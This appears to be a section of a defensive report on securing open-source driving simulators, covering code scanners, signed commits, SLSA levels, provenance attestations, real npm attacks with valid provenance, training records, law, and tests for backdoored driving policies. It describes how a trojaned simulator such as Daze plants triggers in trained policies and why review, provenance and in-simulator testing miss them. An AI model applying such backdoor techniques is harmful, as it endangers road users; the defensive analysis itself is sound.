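SUMO has no game-engine artwork, but it has a similar problem with prebuilt libraries, the compiled components that other projects supply. Its developers keep a large collection of these and find it tiresome to maintain. On 8 October 2026, they discussed where to host it, and the options included GitLab, archive files on their own server and existing package managers. They also considered publishing only the recipes for building the libraries. That would be the best choice for reviewers, because a recipe is text and a suspicious line would appear in the diff. Users would still need some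 assurance that the compiled library came from the recipe, which signatures and build records could provide.

### What scanners found in driving software

Scanners can check much more code than a team of volunteers can. In 2025, Haque and colleagues ran several on three open-source driving systems: Apollo, openpilot and Autoware Core, which is only part of Autoware. These scanners use static analysis, which searches source code for risky patterns without running it. Flawfinder scans C and C++, Bandit scans Python, and Semgrep scans both and also checks outside libraries for known vulnerabilities.

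| | Apollo | Autoware Core | openpilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and C++ files scanned | 1,957 | 605 | 432 |
| Flawfinder warnings | 604 | 26 | 310 |
| Python files scanned | 314 | 25 | 481 |
| Bandit warnings | 121 | 9 | 1,179 |
| Semgrep warnings about the code | 71 | 7 | 57 |
| Outside libraries scanned by Semgrep | 1,515 | 0 | 314 |
| Semgrep warnings about those libraries | 91 | 0 | 1 |

Semgrep's most common warning flagged 34 places in the code where an attacker might be able to insert operating system commands. Semgrep also flagged 16 cases where a program might open files outside the intended folder. An attacker could use such weaknesses to take over a computer.

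The warning totals are a poor basis for ranking the three projects. More than half of the Flawfinder and Bandit warnings came from openpilot's Python code, and most of those concerned error handling. Bandit puts ordinary "assert" statements in that category, and programmers routinely use them in tests, so many of the warnings may be harmless. The paper also lists the 1,179 warnings as "vulnerable files", which cannot be right because openpilot had only 481 Python files.

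Autoware Core's perfect score for outside libraries means even less, because Semgrep did not scan any of those libraries. A second pair of tools also reported no known vulnerabilities in Autoware Core, but found them in 84 of Apollo's 1,532 components. Several of the most serious cases in Apollo were in JavaScript packages, which are more typical of web pages than of vehicle control software.

Haque and colleagues acknowledge that their tools produce false alarms and miss real problems, and that the results describe the software at a single moment. For trojaned simulators, the more important limit is that a scanner recognises only code that resembles a known mistake, and a library check recognises only versions that somebody has already reported. Neither can check whether a friction value suits a wet road or whether a simulated driver has a good reason to slow down, so a malicious change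 written in tidy, correct code could pass all of these scans.

Scanners could still help reviewers decide where to spend their time. Semgrep lets a project write its own rules, so CARLA or SUMO could use it to flag any change to the code that carries out a policy's actions, calculates rewards or produces sensor readings. During a surge of pull requests, a specialist would then know which few to read most carefully.

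## What signatures and build records prove

After reviewers approve a change, an attacker could still tamper with the code in storage, during the build or on the download server. Signatures and build records let a user check for such tampering, but they don't show whether the approved code is harmless.

### Signed commits

Git, which most projects use to record their commits, lets people type any name into the author field, so the XZ Utils record did not show for certain whether Lasse Collin or Jia Tan had switched off a security feature. Contributors can prevent such confusion by signing their commits with a private key. GitHub's *About commit signature verification* explains that the site checks each signature against a public key on the contributor's account and marks valid ones "Verified".

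The signature proves that someone with the contributor's key signed that exact commit, so an outsider cannot pass off a change as a trusted developer's work. It does not prove that the developer made the commit. GitHub signs any commit that a user makes through its website, so an attacker who had taken over an account could get a "Verified" badge that way. A commit also stays "Verified" after its author revokes the key, so anyone investigating a stolen key would need to check dates as well as badges.

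### Levels for source code and builds

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry standard that grades how well a project protects its code and its builds. Version 1.2 has separate levels for the two, and each level includes the ones below it.

| Level | What it requires | Example of what it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | Keep the code in a version control system | Confusion about which version someone used |
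| Source 2 | Preserve the history and record how each version came about | Moving a release label to a malicious version |
| Source 3 | Enforce the project's own rules automatically | Skipping a compulsory test |
| Source 4 | Have two trusted people agree to every change | One maintainer adding code alone |
| Build 1 | Record how the package was built | Building from the wrong commit by mistake |
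| Build 2 | Build on a hosted platform that signs the record | Swapping the file after the build |
| Build 3 | Isolate builds from each other and from the signing keys | Tampering during the build |

SUMO's committers can add their own changes without approval, so the project falls short of SLSA source level 4. Autoware's code-owner rule comes closer, but SLSA's *Source* also requires continuous evidence that the project enforces its rules. Level 4 covers only changes made after a project adopts it, so malicious code merged earlier could remain.

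SLSA warns projects against making exceptions to their review rules. In its example, a project reviews everything except documentation, and an attacker submits a malicious program disguised as a help file. If CARLA had the same exception, its 79 text files of instructions for AI assistants would be an obvious target.

Source level 4 still depends on the reviewers. SLSA states that it does not currently address two reviewers who collude, a reviewer who approves without reading, or a harmful change that looks harmless. It recommends that review systems display non-text files in a form people can understand, for example by showing a changed image, but a reviewer would need much more than an image to check a simulated town.

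SLSA's *Build* describes a level 1 build record as trivial to forge, because nobody has to sign it. At level 2, the hosted platform creates and signs the record, so an attacker who replaces the finished file cannot easily produce a matching record. Level 3 protects the build itself with stronger isolation, which would have made the attack on SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, harder. In that attack, which SLSA cites, intruders compromised the build platform and added malicious behaviour to each build.

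A build record is useful only if someone compares it with what they expected. Under SLSA, users are meant to check the source location, the branch, the build instructions and any settings passed to the build. Someone who checked only that a valid record existed might accept a simulator built from an attacker's copy of the project. An SLSA build level also does not cover dependencies, so a simulator at build level 3 could include a library with no protection.

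### Sigstore signatures and in-toto attestations

Publishers have traditionally signed software with a key that lasts for years, and anyone who steals the key can sign malware with it. Sigstore avoids long-lived keys. According to npm's *Generating provenance statements*, part of the manual for the main registry of JavaScript packages, the process works as follows:

1. The build system presents a token that identifies the build.
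2. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a short-lived certificate containing the build's details.
3. The build system signs with that certificate.
4. Sigstore adds an entry to a public log in which later alterations would be visible.

A signature tied to a build system's identity proves that whoever controlled that identity signed a particular file or statement at a recorded time. If users accept only signatures from that identity, an attacker who finds an old signing key on a maintainer's laptop can't use it to get a file accepted. An attacker who hijacks the build system itself can still get a genuine certificate.

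An in-toto attestation is a signed statement about a file. It identifies the file by its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if even one byte does. The example in GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) gives a package's name, version and SHA-512 hash, followed by details of the source and the build. The attestation proves that its signer made these statements about this exact file. An attacker cannot reuse a clean simulator's attestation for a malicious one, because the hashes will not match.

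Sigstore establishes who signed an in-toto statement, which sets out what the signer claims. The claim can still be false if the signer was mistaken, dishonest or compromised.

### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools and instructions gets an identical file, down to the last byte. Two independent builders can then compare hashes:

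H(official file) = H(independently built file)

If the hashes match, the official file contains what the source and the build tools produce. An attacker who broke into the official build machine, as in the SolarWinds case, would also have to break into the independent builder's machine or corrupt a tool that both use. Under SLSA, a later reproducible build is one accepted way to generate a trustworthy record.

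The method would also have helped detect the XZ Utils attack, part of which appeared only in the packaged release. A build from the public repository should have differed from the official one. That difference alone would not have proved an attack, because release packages often contain harmless generated files.

Honest projects can also produce builds that don't match, because a compiler may insert the date or process files in a different order, which changes the hash. Maintainers of a simulator built on a game engine have to control these details across the engine, the compiled maps and many libraries. They could start with a smaller component, such as the Python library that connects a user's program to the simulator.

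Matching hashes reveal nothing about malicious instructions in the source. Both builders would compile those faithfully.

### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components in a program and their versions. SLSA compares it to the ingredient label on food. The list records what its author believes the program contains, and a signature can show that nobody has altered the list since it was signed.

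Its main use is to keep a known bad component out. If a simulator's container image included one of the two malicious versions of XZ Utils, an automated check could find the name and version on the list and refuse to run the image. That check would not have worked before Freund discovered the backdoor, because nobody yet knew which versions to refuse.

In addition to the usual libraries, a simulator's component list should include maps, vehicle models, traffic agents and any neural network that alters the images, since all of these can affect what a policy learns.

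### Checking one simulator release

Suppose a developer downloads version 2.4 of an open-source simulator. The project states on its website that one particular automated workflow builds its releases from the main branch. The developer computes the hash of the download, gets the signed build record, and makes three checks.

| Check | File swapped after the build | Malicious change merged by a maintainer |
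|---|---|---|
| The recorded source commit belongs to the main branch | Passes | Passes |
| The recorded builder is the project's release workflow | Passes | Passes |
| The download's hash matches the hash in the signed record | **Fails** | Passes |

If an attacker breaks into the download server and replaces the simulator, the genuine signed build record still describes the original file, so only comparing the downloaded file's hash with the expected one reveals the swap. The developer must take the expected hash from the signed record, because an attacker who can replace the file can probably also change a hash printed beside the download link. The check must also fail if the record is missing, or the attacker could avoid detection by deleting it.

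In the second case, a maintainer has merged a change that makes the simulator penalise a policy for ignoring a trigger, as Daze does. The commit is in the main branch, the usual workflow compiled it, and nobody altered the result. All three checks pass, and a reproducible-build check would too. If the maintainer had signed the commit, that signature would also be valid.

After somebody discovers the malicious change, investigators can still use the records to identify the commit, the account that wrote it and the one that approved it. They can then examine everything else those accounts contributed.

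A developer can make these checks only if the project publishes a record. According to SLSA, most software today is difficult or impossible to trace securely to its source. In a sample check in npm's manual, all 1,267 of a project's packages had the registry's own signature, but only 74 (about 6%) had attestations. The example shows that a project can depend mostly on packages without attestations, but one example can't establish how common attestations were across npm in 2025 or 2026.

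npm has tried to make records easier to produce. Projects that use its "trusted publishing" system, which replaces stored passwords with a temporary identity for each build, get them automatically. But npm accepts only builds that run on certain cloud services, and GitHub (2023) notes that the source repository must be public. A simulator compiled on a maintainer's own workstation would not qualify under rules like these.

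### Malicious packages with valid provenance

On 28 August 2026, an attacker published ten malicious versions of @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen, a JavaScript tool with about 671,000 downloads a month. The security company Endor Labs reported that the package had valid npm provenance. *@7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Compromised Through an Exposed npm Publishing Workflow* (Sharma, 2026) supports this with npm's record, which links the published package to the project's real release workflow. Corgea (2026) reports the same detail from the maintainer's public discussion of the attack.

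In the message accompanying the fix, quoted in SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* (2026), the maintainer explained that anyone could start the release workflow by posting a certain comment on a pull request. The workflow then ran code from that pull request with permission to publish, so the attacker didn't need a password or a maintainer's approval.

The first malicious version appeared just after 20:00 UTC, and a member of the public reported it 18 minutes later. Less than a minute later, the attacker began publishing a second batch. npm had removed all ten versions by about 23:11. OSV's *MAL-2026-15494* (2026), a public advisory, lists the same ten versions and advises anyone who installed one to treat the computer as fully compromised.

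npm's manual had already warned that provenance "does not guarantee the package has no malicious code". Here it correctly identified the workflow, and an attacker had misused that workflow. A comparison with the source would have been more revealing. Sharma found no reviewed source release that matched the malicious packages, and SafeDep found that one had grown from 232 kilobytes to 6.4 megabytes, almost all of it from a single new file.

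Six weeks earlier, an attack on AsyncAPI, another JavaScript project, more closely resembled the example of the merged change. Microsoft (2026) reports that on 14 July the attacker added commits through the project's automated account, and the normal release system then published five malicious versions. Their provenance correctly named the repository, the workflow and the commits. Because the malicious code was in the commits, comparing each package with its source would have shown no mismatch. Somebody had demonstrated the underlying weakness in April, and a proposed fix was still under review when the attack happened.

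The same thing had happened on a larger scale in May. According to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), attackers published 84 malicious versions of TanStack's packages in six minutes. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* calls this the first documented case of malicious npm packages with valid provenance. On PyPI, the malicious Ultralytics releases had already carried valid provenance in December 2024.

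In one step of the TanStack attack, the attackers planted files in a cache that later builds reused, according to a GitLab advisory. SLSA's build level 3 requires a platform to stop one build from influencing another. A valid provenance record is therefore weak evidence that the platform kept builds apart, unless someone has also assessed the platform.

As with Ultralytics, the attackers in all three cases bypassed human review. A simulator project could prevent similar attacks by never running an outsider's code in a job that can publish releases. This would not stop a dishonest maintainer, whose malicious release would have equally valid provenance.

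### Records for trained models

A simulator's provenance records don't cover the policies that developers train in it. If somebody discovers two years later that a release was trojaned, a company may not know which of its policies are affected unless it recorded which release each training run used.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Hash and source commit of the simulator | Two copies with the same version number may differ |
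| Hashes of maps, vehicles and other assets | Malicious content can arrive separately from the code |
| Versions of libraries and training code | The fault may lie outside the simulator |
| Settings for sensors, traffic, weather and reward | They show whether the affected part was in use |
| Random seeds | They help to recreate the same situations |
| Earlier models used as a starting point or teacher | A backdoor may pass from one model to another |
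| Hash of the finished model | It ties the record to one exact file |

An in-toto attestation could hold all of this, with the model as the file it describes. A separate program should compute the hashes before the simulator starts. Otherwise, malicious code that could edit the record might replace its own hash with a clean one.

Suppose a company has trained 200 policies and learns that one simulator release contained a malicious map. Its records show that 30 policies trained in that release and 12 of them used the map. Another 5 learned from one of the 12. The company can withdraw these 17 policies and retrain them in a clean simulator, starting with the 12. Without the records, it would have to suspect all 200.

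The company should retrain from new random weights and replace the teacher models before the models that learn from them. If the malicious code were in the simulator's core instead of the map, the company could use the same records to identify all 30 policies and their descendants.

A mismatch between an old model and one retrained from the same random seed would not prove tampering. The same seed should produce the same weather and traffic, but graphics processors can add numbers in a different order each time, and the tiny rounding differences can grow during training. Two runs of an untampered simulator may therefore produce different policies, so the developer would still need to test how the old and retrained policies behave.

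The company also needs its own copy of the simulator. GitHub says npm can no longer establish a package's provenance if the source repository disappears. A simulator would have the same problem if its owner closed the project, as LG did with LGSVL. Investigators would then have a hash but no program to examine. Saving each release that trained a deployed policy costs little compared with retraining the policy.

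### What the law requires

The four sets of rules that appear relevant to this risk place most of their duties on companies that sell vehicles or software. None explicitly requires a record of which simulator trained a driving policy.

| Rules | Do they reach a training simulator? | Do they reach open-source code? |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155, on vehicle cybersecurity | Indirectly, as a risk the car maker may have to manage | Only through the car maker |
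| UN rules on automated driving, including Regulation 157 | Mainly if the simulator also supplies test evidence | Yes, if the maker relies on it for that evidence |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, if somebody supplies it commercially in the EU | Partly, with lighter duties for some non-profit bodies |
| US connected-vehicle rule | No, because it does not run in the vehicle | Mostly not |

UN Regulation 155 applies to manufacturers seeking approval for a vehicle type in countries that apply it, such as Japan and EU members. They must have a system for managing cybersecurity risks during development, production and later use. They must also assess the risks to each vehicle type and manage those that come from suppliers. The regulation does not mention training simulators, but a backdoored driving policy would be a risk to the vehicle, so an approval authority could reasonably ask how the manufacturer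 had protected its training.

The regulation is less clear about a free simulator that a maker has downloaded. One provision concerns "contracted suppliers", and a volunteer project has no contract with the maker. The maker is still responsible for the vehicle's risks, but the project's maintainers are not legally obliged to help.

UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, lets manufacturers use simulation to support a safety case if they show what the tool is meant to do and that its results agree with physical tests. The broader UN guidelines on automated driving advise manufacturers to keep the versions of simulation tools that produced evidence for approval. These provisions concern whether a simulator is accurate enough for testing. A trojaned simulator could meet that standard and still plant a backdoor during training, because Daze leaves the simulated physics accurate.

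The EU Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and connected products sold in the EU. Reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. The Act excludes vehicles covered by the EU's vehicle-safety regulation, so it does not require a car maker to investigate the simulator used to train its driving policy.

A company that sells a simulator built on CARLA's code must take reasonable care when choosing and integrating that code, and must draw up a bill of materials covering at least the product's top-level dependencies. It must also report any vulnerability it finds in an open-source component to that component's maintainers, which could give CARLA's maintainers some outside help.

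Volunteers who publish free software outside any commercial activity have no such duties. The Act creates an intermediate category, the "open-source software steward", for organisations that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. Stewards must have a cybersecurity policy and cooperate with the authorities, but the Act exempts them from fines. The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts SUMO, seems to fit this category. A smaller simulator project's status would depend on how it is organised and who its software is for.

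From model year 2027, the US connected-vehicle rule restricts the sale of passenger vehicles with certain connectivity or automated-driving software from companies linked to China or Russia. It covers only software that runs in the vehicle, so it doesn't apply to a simulator on a developer's computer. It also exempts open-source software unless a company has modified it for its own product without sharing the changes.

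A driving policy trained in that simulator runs in the vehicle, so the rule could apply to it if a company with the relevant foreign links had developed it. But an American company could train its policy in a trojaned simulator, install the policy in a car and comply fully, because compliance depends on who supplied the vehicle's software, not on how that software was trained.

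## Testing a simulator and the policies trained in it

A record of which simulator trained each policy helps only once somebody suspects the simulator. If reviewers have already approved a malicious change, the first warning will probably have to come from a test. Developers can test whether the simulator behaves as it should, or test the finished policy for unintended responses.

### Three ways to test a simulator

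Differential testing runs the same scenario in two versions of a program and compares the results. If a simulator's release notes list only a new map, cars on the old maps should move as before. This method cannot reveal a trojan that both versions contain. A large legitimate update, such as a new game engine, can change so many results that a malicious difference would be hard to find.

A developer can run the same scenario in two independent simulators, since an attacker would then have to plant the same behaviour in both. But simulators with different names can share components. Udacity and Donkey, which researchers often use to test lane-keeping software, both run on the Unity game engine, and a CARLA user may rely on SUMO for traffic.

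In the third method, the developer feeds steering, throttle and brake commands recorded from a real drive into the simulator and compares the simulated path with the recorded one. Emergency stops are especially useful. In the earlier tyre example, lowering the friction value from 0.8 to 0.7 added 3.6 metres to a hard stop from 20 m/s, but it would barely change a gentle one. Replaying a drive is a weaker test of traffic, because the recorded cars cannot react if the simulated car strays from the recorded path.

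Replaying recorded human drives might also expose Daze, even though Rathbun and colleagues designed it not to change the simulator's physics. The recorded driver would seldom make the attacker's chosen move when the trigger appeared, so the simulator would start substituting random actions and the car would leave its recorded path. Nobody has tested this. Replay would expose the attack only if the malicious code were active at the time, so the developer should use the same build and settings as in training.

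### How much untampered simulators vary

All three methods look for differences, but untampered simulators also produce many. *A Study on the Challenges of Using Robotics Simulators for Testing* (Afzal, Katz and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 82 robotics developers and identified unrepeatable results as one of ten main challenges. Later studies measured the problem in driving simulators.

In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran each scenario ten times without changing it or the driving program. They counted a scenario as "flaky" if the car committed different traffic violations in different runs.

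In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran 592 scenarios in both a detailed simulator and a simpler, faster one, and checked whether the safety verdict was the same in both. The driving programs were Autoware Mini, a small version of Autoware, and FrenetiX, a motion planner from the Technical University of Munich. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) searched for roads on which lane-keeping programs failed, then checked whether each failure recurred in all three of their simulators.

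| Comparison | How often the results differed |
|---|---|
| CARLA, ten runs of each scenario | 43.6% of 220 scenarios |
| MetaDrive, ten runs of each scenario | 0.3% of 1,000 scenarios |
| Autoware Mini in CARLA and a simple simulator | 21.5% of scenarios |
| FrenetiX in BeamNG.tech and a simple simulator | 37.7% of scenarios |
| Lane keeping in Udacity, Donkey and BeamNG | 53% of the failures found in one simulator did not recur in all three |

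The first two rows cannot be used to rank CARLA against MetaDrive, because the driving programs and scenarios differed, and MetaDrive's scenarios had no pedestrians or cyclists. In one flaky CARLA scenario, another car sometimes pulled ahead before cutting in and caused a severe crash. In other runs it stayed behind, and the collision was mild enough for the tested car to finish its route. A developer who ran the old and new versions of a simulator once each could easily mistake such a difference for the effect of a code change.

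Much of CARLA's variation seems to begin when it sets up a scenario. In 217 of the 220 scenarios, the runs had already diverged by the third set of sensor readings. If CARLA's developers could fix the set-up, comparisons between versions would become much more sensitive. Osikowicz and colleagues also report that the similarity between two CARLA runs fell below 10% within 12 simulated seconds. The runs were more alike than this figure suggests, because the measure multiplies together the similarity of every reading and command so far, and there are 480 of these in 12 seconds. An average similarity of 99.5% would bring the product down to 9%.

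Some precautions take little effort. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) measured how far cars and pedestrians in CARLA strayed from their average paths when the same scenario ran repeatedly. The deviation reached 59 centimetres under some conditions, but stayed within 1 centimetre when the computer used no more than 75% of its capacity and each run ended at the first collision. The extra 3.6 metres of stopping distance in the tyre example is much larger than either deviation, so it would be obvious.

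The problem affects more than one simulator. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) studied two open-source simulators. It found unstable results in 4–68% of tests by one measure and in up to 74% by another, depending on the set-up, according to *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026). Results also differ between commercial simulators. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) ran the same tests of a pedestrian-detection system in two of them and found notable differences in the safety violations and in how cars and pedestrians moved.

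Simulators disagree mainly in dangerous situations, which matter most to a tester. In the SimFusion study, both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios, so nearly all their agreement was about safe driving. Each simulator reproduced at most about a quarter of the failures that the other reported. According to the paper, the simple simulators missed more failures than they falsely reported, but the percentages in one of its footnotes imply the opposite.

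### What a useful comparison costs

Repeated runs can separate a real change from background variation, but they take time. Suppose a car crashes in 20% of runs of a scenario with the old version of a simulator and in 40% with the new one. Ten runs of each would typically produce two crashes with the old version and four with the new, a difference that could easily arise by chance. At the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need about 80 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the change.

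CARLA often runs slower than real time, and the scenarios in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) took about 13 minutes each on average. At that speed, 160 runs of one scenario would take one machine nearly 35 hours. A company could spread the work across many machines, but a university group would probably have to limit itself to a few scenarios.

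For SimFusion, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues trained a small model to predict from a scenario's description whether two simulators would agree. They used it to decide which tests needed the slower simulator, and found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as when they ran every test in the slower one. A defender could train a similar model to learn where two trusted simulator versions normally disagree, then investigate disagreements that the model did not predict.

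Such a system would raise many false alarms. For emergency braking, about one in five scenarios where the model predicted agreement produced a disagreement, even without tampering. The defender would also have to learn the normal pattern from versions known to be clean.

### Faults that tests have traced to a simulator

Tests of driving software have occasionally exposed faults in the simulator instead. *Driving Quality-Guided Fuzzing* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2022) presents DriveFuzz, a program that automatically generates driving scenarios in CARLA. It varies the traffic, pedestrians, weather and slippery patches, and favours changes that make the car drive more recklessly. When the car crashes, gets stuck or breaks a traffic rule, the researchers replay the recorded data to find the cause.

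DriveFuzz led to 33 new bugs, 30 of them in two driving programs and three in CARLA itself:

- CARLA did not always apply the driving program's commands properly. In one test, Autoware steered further and further left to stay on its path, but the simulated car did not turn enough and hit a building.
- A map listed a dead end blocked by gas tanks as a usable lane, so a car could follow its planned route and get stuck.
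- The same simulation occasionally gave inconsistent results.

CARLA's developers had confirmed the first and third bugs by the time of publication. Nothing suggests that anyone planted them.

The steering bug is an encouraging precedent for defenders, because Daze also interferes with how a simulator carries out commands. Kim and colleagues found the cause by comparing Autoware's commands with the car's movements. A developer could use a simple model of the car to make the same comparison at every step of training, and investigate any movement that doesn't follow from the commands. But the bug caused a visible crash while the researchers were looking for crashes. During reinforcement learning, an untrained policy crashes so often that few people would examine each crash.

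Differences between computers can also look like tampering. Eclipse SUMO's minutes for 18 June 2026 list the failing Linux tests under "platform dependent results". An investigator who ran a suspect SUMO release on Linux and a trusted one on Windows might therefore find a difference caused by the platform, not the release. Both versions should run on the same operating system, and preferably on the same machine.

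### Encountering an altered step and recognising it

Even a short recording from a trojaned simulator would probably capture some of the evidence. If the simulator alters each step independently with probability p, the chance that n steps include at least one altered step is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the simulator alters each step independently with probability p, a test needs at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) steps to have a 95% chance of including an altered one. That is 299 steps if p is 1% and 998 if p is 0.3%, or about 15 and 50 seconds of simulated driving at 20 steps per second.

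Real alterations might not be independent. Daze's random actions last several steps at a time, so altered steps would come in groups. If 1% of steps were altered in groups of ten, a new group would begin about once every 1,000 steps, and the developer would need roughly 3,000 steps, which is still only two and a half minutes of driving. At a rate of 0.3%, a training run of 300 million samples, like the one by Jaeger and colleagues, would contain 900,000 altered steps.

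Altered simulation steps are difficult to recognise because developers use domain randomisation, so an odd patch in an image or a sudden swerve may be intentional. Suppose an automated check catches 90% of altered steps and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones. In a million steps, of which 0.3% are altered, it would correctly flag 2,700 and wrongly flag 9,970, so only about one alarm in five would be genuine.

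Separating deliberate variation from other changes would help developers detect tampering. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend that simulators control intentional randomness with explicit seeds, so that others can repeat it. A developer could also record every deliberate change to the weather, sensors and controls, and investigate anything in the training data that this record does not explain. Switching the variation off for a short test should also make it much easier to see an unexplained object or a command that the simulator did not carry out.

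To check a release for tampering, testers have to compare its runs with something outside the release, such as an older version, another simulator or a real-world drive. If the malicious code used the same seed as the rest of the program, two runs of the same release could match because both contain the same altered steps.

### Searching a policy for its trigger

A developer who finds nothing wrong with the simulator can still examine the policy. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that searches for inputs that make a policy fail. (This is a different team from the one that planted backdoors in MetaDrive policies.) The method does not need the policy's weights or training data, but it needs a simulator in which to try possible triggers.

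It treats the search as a game against the policy. In a two-player task, a possible trigger is a sequence of moves by the opponent, a₁ to a_T. Its score is the reward that the policy loses:

Q = expected value of Σ γ^(t−1) × (−r_t), for t from 1 to T

where r_t is the policy's reward at step t and γ is the discount on later rewards. A high score means that the policy did badly. The search then works as follows:

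1. It builds a tree in which each branch is a different sequence of moves.
2. To extend a branch, it either picks a move at random or picks one close to the most damaging move found so far.
3. It runs the policy in the simulator against that sequence and calculates the score.
4. It passes the highest scores back up the tree, so that later attempts concentrate on the most damaging branches.
5. It replays the best candidates to confirm that they reliably make the policy fail.

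Chen and colleagues tested the search on a simulated mobile-phone network and two simulated robot contests. In the contests, a pair of four-legged "ants" or two-legged "humanoids" compete to reach a goal. They ran each search with 500 random seeds and up to 1,000 attempts per seed. The table shows the share of searches that found at least one working trigger. PolicyCleanse is an earlier method that trains a second policy to look for triggers.

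| Task | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Humanoid | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Phone network, backdoor easily activated | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Phone network, moderately hard to activate | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Phone network, rarely activated | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

Plan2Cleanse found no triggers in policies without backdoors. A developer who got frequent false alarms from a tool would soon ignore its warnings. Random moves found a trigger in more than half the ant searches, so the ant result is less impressive than it looks.

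Plan2Cleanse can also protect a policy while it is running. If an opponent's move is close to a known trigger, it simulates several possible responses a few steps ahead and substitutes the best one. With the trigger present, this raised the humanoid's win rate from 34.7% to 53.3%. A policy with no backdoor won 47.0% of the time, so some of the gain must have come from looking ahead rather than from neutralising the backdoor. In the ant contest, Plan2Cleanse won 31.3% of the time, compared with 40.3% for PolicyCleanse.

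None of the tasks involved driving. The search would have far more to try in a road scene, including every object, marking and movement by another vehicle, and each attempt would take longer in a detailed simulator. The protective mode would be even harder to use in a car. Each correction in the humanoid contest took about 2,000 simulated steps, and a car that makes 20 decisions a second has 50 milliseconds for each decision. CARLA could not simulate that many steps in that time, so the car would need a much simpler model of its surroundings.

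### Defences that need clean data

Earlier defences can weaken a backdoor without finding the exact trigger, but many need examples the attacker has not altered. BIRD looks for the parts of a neural network that are most sensitive to a backdoor and suppresses them with further training. State sanitisation, the filtering defence described above, learns from clean examples which features of a state to let through.

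Chen and colleagues compared these methods on two Atari games, using a small image patch as the trigger. Without the trigger, the backdoored policies scored 1.00 in Pong and 22.9 in Breakout.

| Defence | Needs the model's weights? | Clean data used | Pong score with trigger | Breakout score with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.03 | 16.3 |
| BIRD | Yes | 30,000 steps (Pong), 50,000 (Breakout) | 0.96 | 19.9 |
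| State sanitisation | No | 12,000 steps | 0.97 | 21.5 |
| Plan2Cleanse | No | None | 0.95 | 20.5 |

BIRD and state sanitisation restored most of the lost performance but made play slightly worse when no trigger was present. Later attacks evaded some of these defences. For example, the normal-looking Breakout trigger described earlier evaded state sanitisation.

A developer of driving software could easily collect twelve thousand steps, which is only ten minutes of driving at 20 steps a second. Finding a safe source for them would be harder. If the developer collected the "clean" steps in the trojaned simulator, some would probably contain the trigger, and state sanitisation might learn to treat it as an ordinary part of the scene. The data would have to come from an independent simulator or from real drives. But real images differ from simulated ones in many ways, so a filter built from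 them might also remove harmless details that the policy needs.

Published defences can be hard to use even with the right data. Chen and colleagues tried to include another method, SHINE, which reconstructs the trigger and retrains the policy to ignore it. They could not reproduce the published results, even after using its official code and exchanging several emails with its first author, which is probably more effort than a small driving company would make.

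### When an automated search finds almost nothing

Many developers of autonomous vehicles already use programs that search for dangerous scenarios, but these may not expose a backdoor. Burbano and colleagues ran a leading tool of this kind against a vehicle whose controller they had backdoored with their BADControl attack, and it found one crash in 30 trials.

One crash could be enough to prompt an investigation, but a tester might easily have missed it. If each trial independently had a 1-in-30 chance of causing a crash, a tester who stopped after ten trials would see no crashes 71% of the time. The tester would need 89 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The rate is also uncertain, because a single crash in 30 trials is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 17%.

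The tester would then have to work out why the car crashed. Delta debugging can help by repeatedly removing parts of a scenario and checking whether the failure still occurs. Valle and colleagues adapted it to simulators whose results vary between runs by repeating the important runs and comparing the failures statistically. They tested it on a lift-control system, a small wheeled robot and a robot arm. The shortened scenarios often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, because they contained fewer irrelevant events that could turn out differently each time.

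If a driving policy has a backdoor, the shortest scenario that still causes the failure should contain the trigger, which investigators could then look for in the simulator's code and in old training data. But the method requires a failure that somebody has already observed, and the proofs about undetectable backdoors rule out any general guarantee that a search will find one.

### Testing outside the training simulator

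A high score in the simulator that trained a policy is weak evidence that the policy is safe. Policies trained with Daze earned roughly normal returns when no trigger was present. The evidence is even weaker when the simulator shows the trigger during a test. The simulator still does not carry out the attacker's chosen action, so the car continues safely and the test records a pass.

The same simulator could make a clean policy look worse than a backdoored one. A policy trained elsewhere would ignore the trigger, and the random actions that followed might make it crash. A developer who compared the two policies' scores might then choose the backdoored one.

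Plan2Cleanse can also miss a backdoor in a trojaned simulator because it looks for lost reward. When the simulator shows its own trigger, a backdoored policy loses no reward by responding to it. The search might still succeed if it added the trigger object itself and the simulator treated the scene as ordinary, but a developer can't count on that. An independent simulator would show the result of the harmful action.

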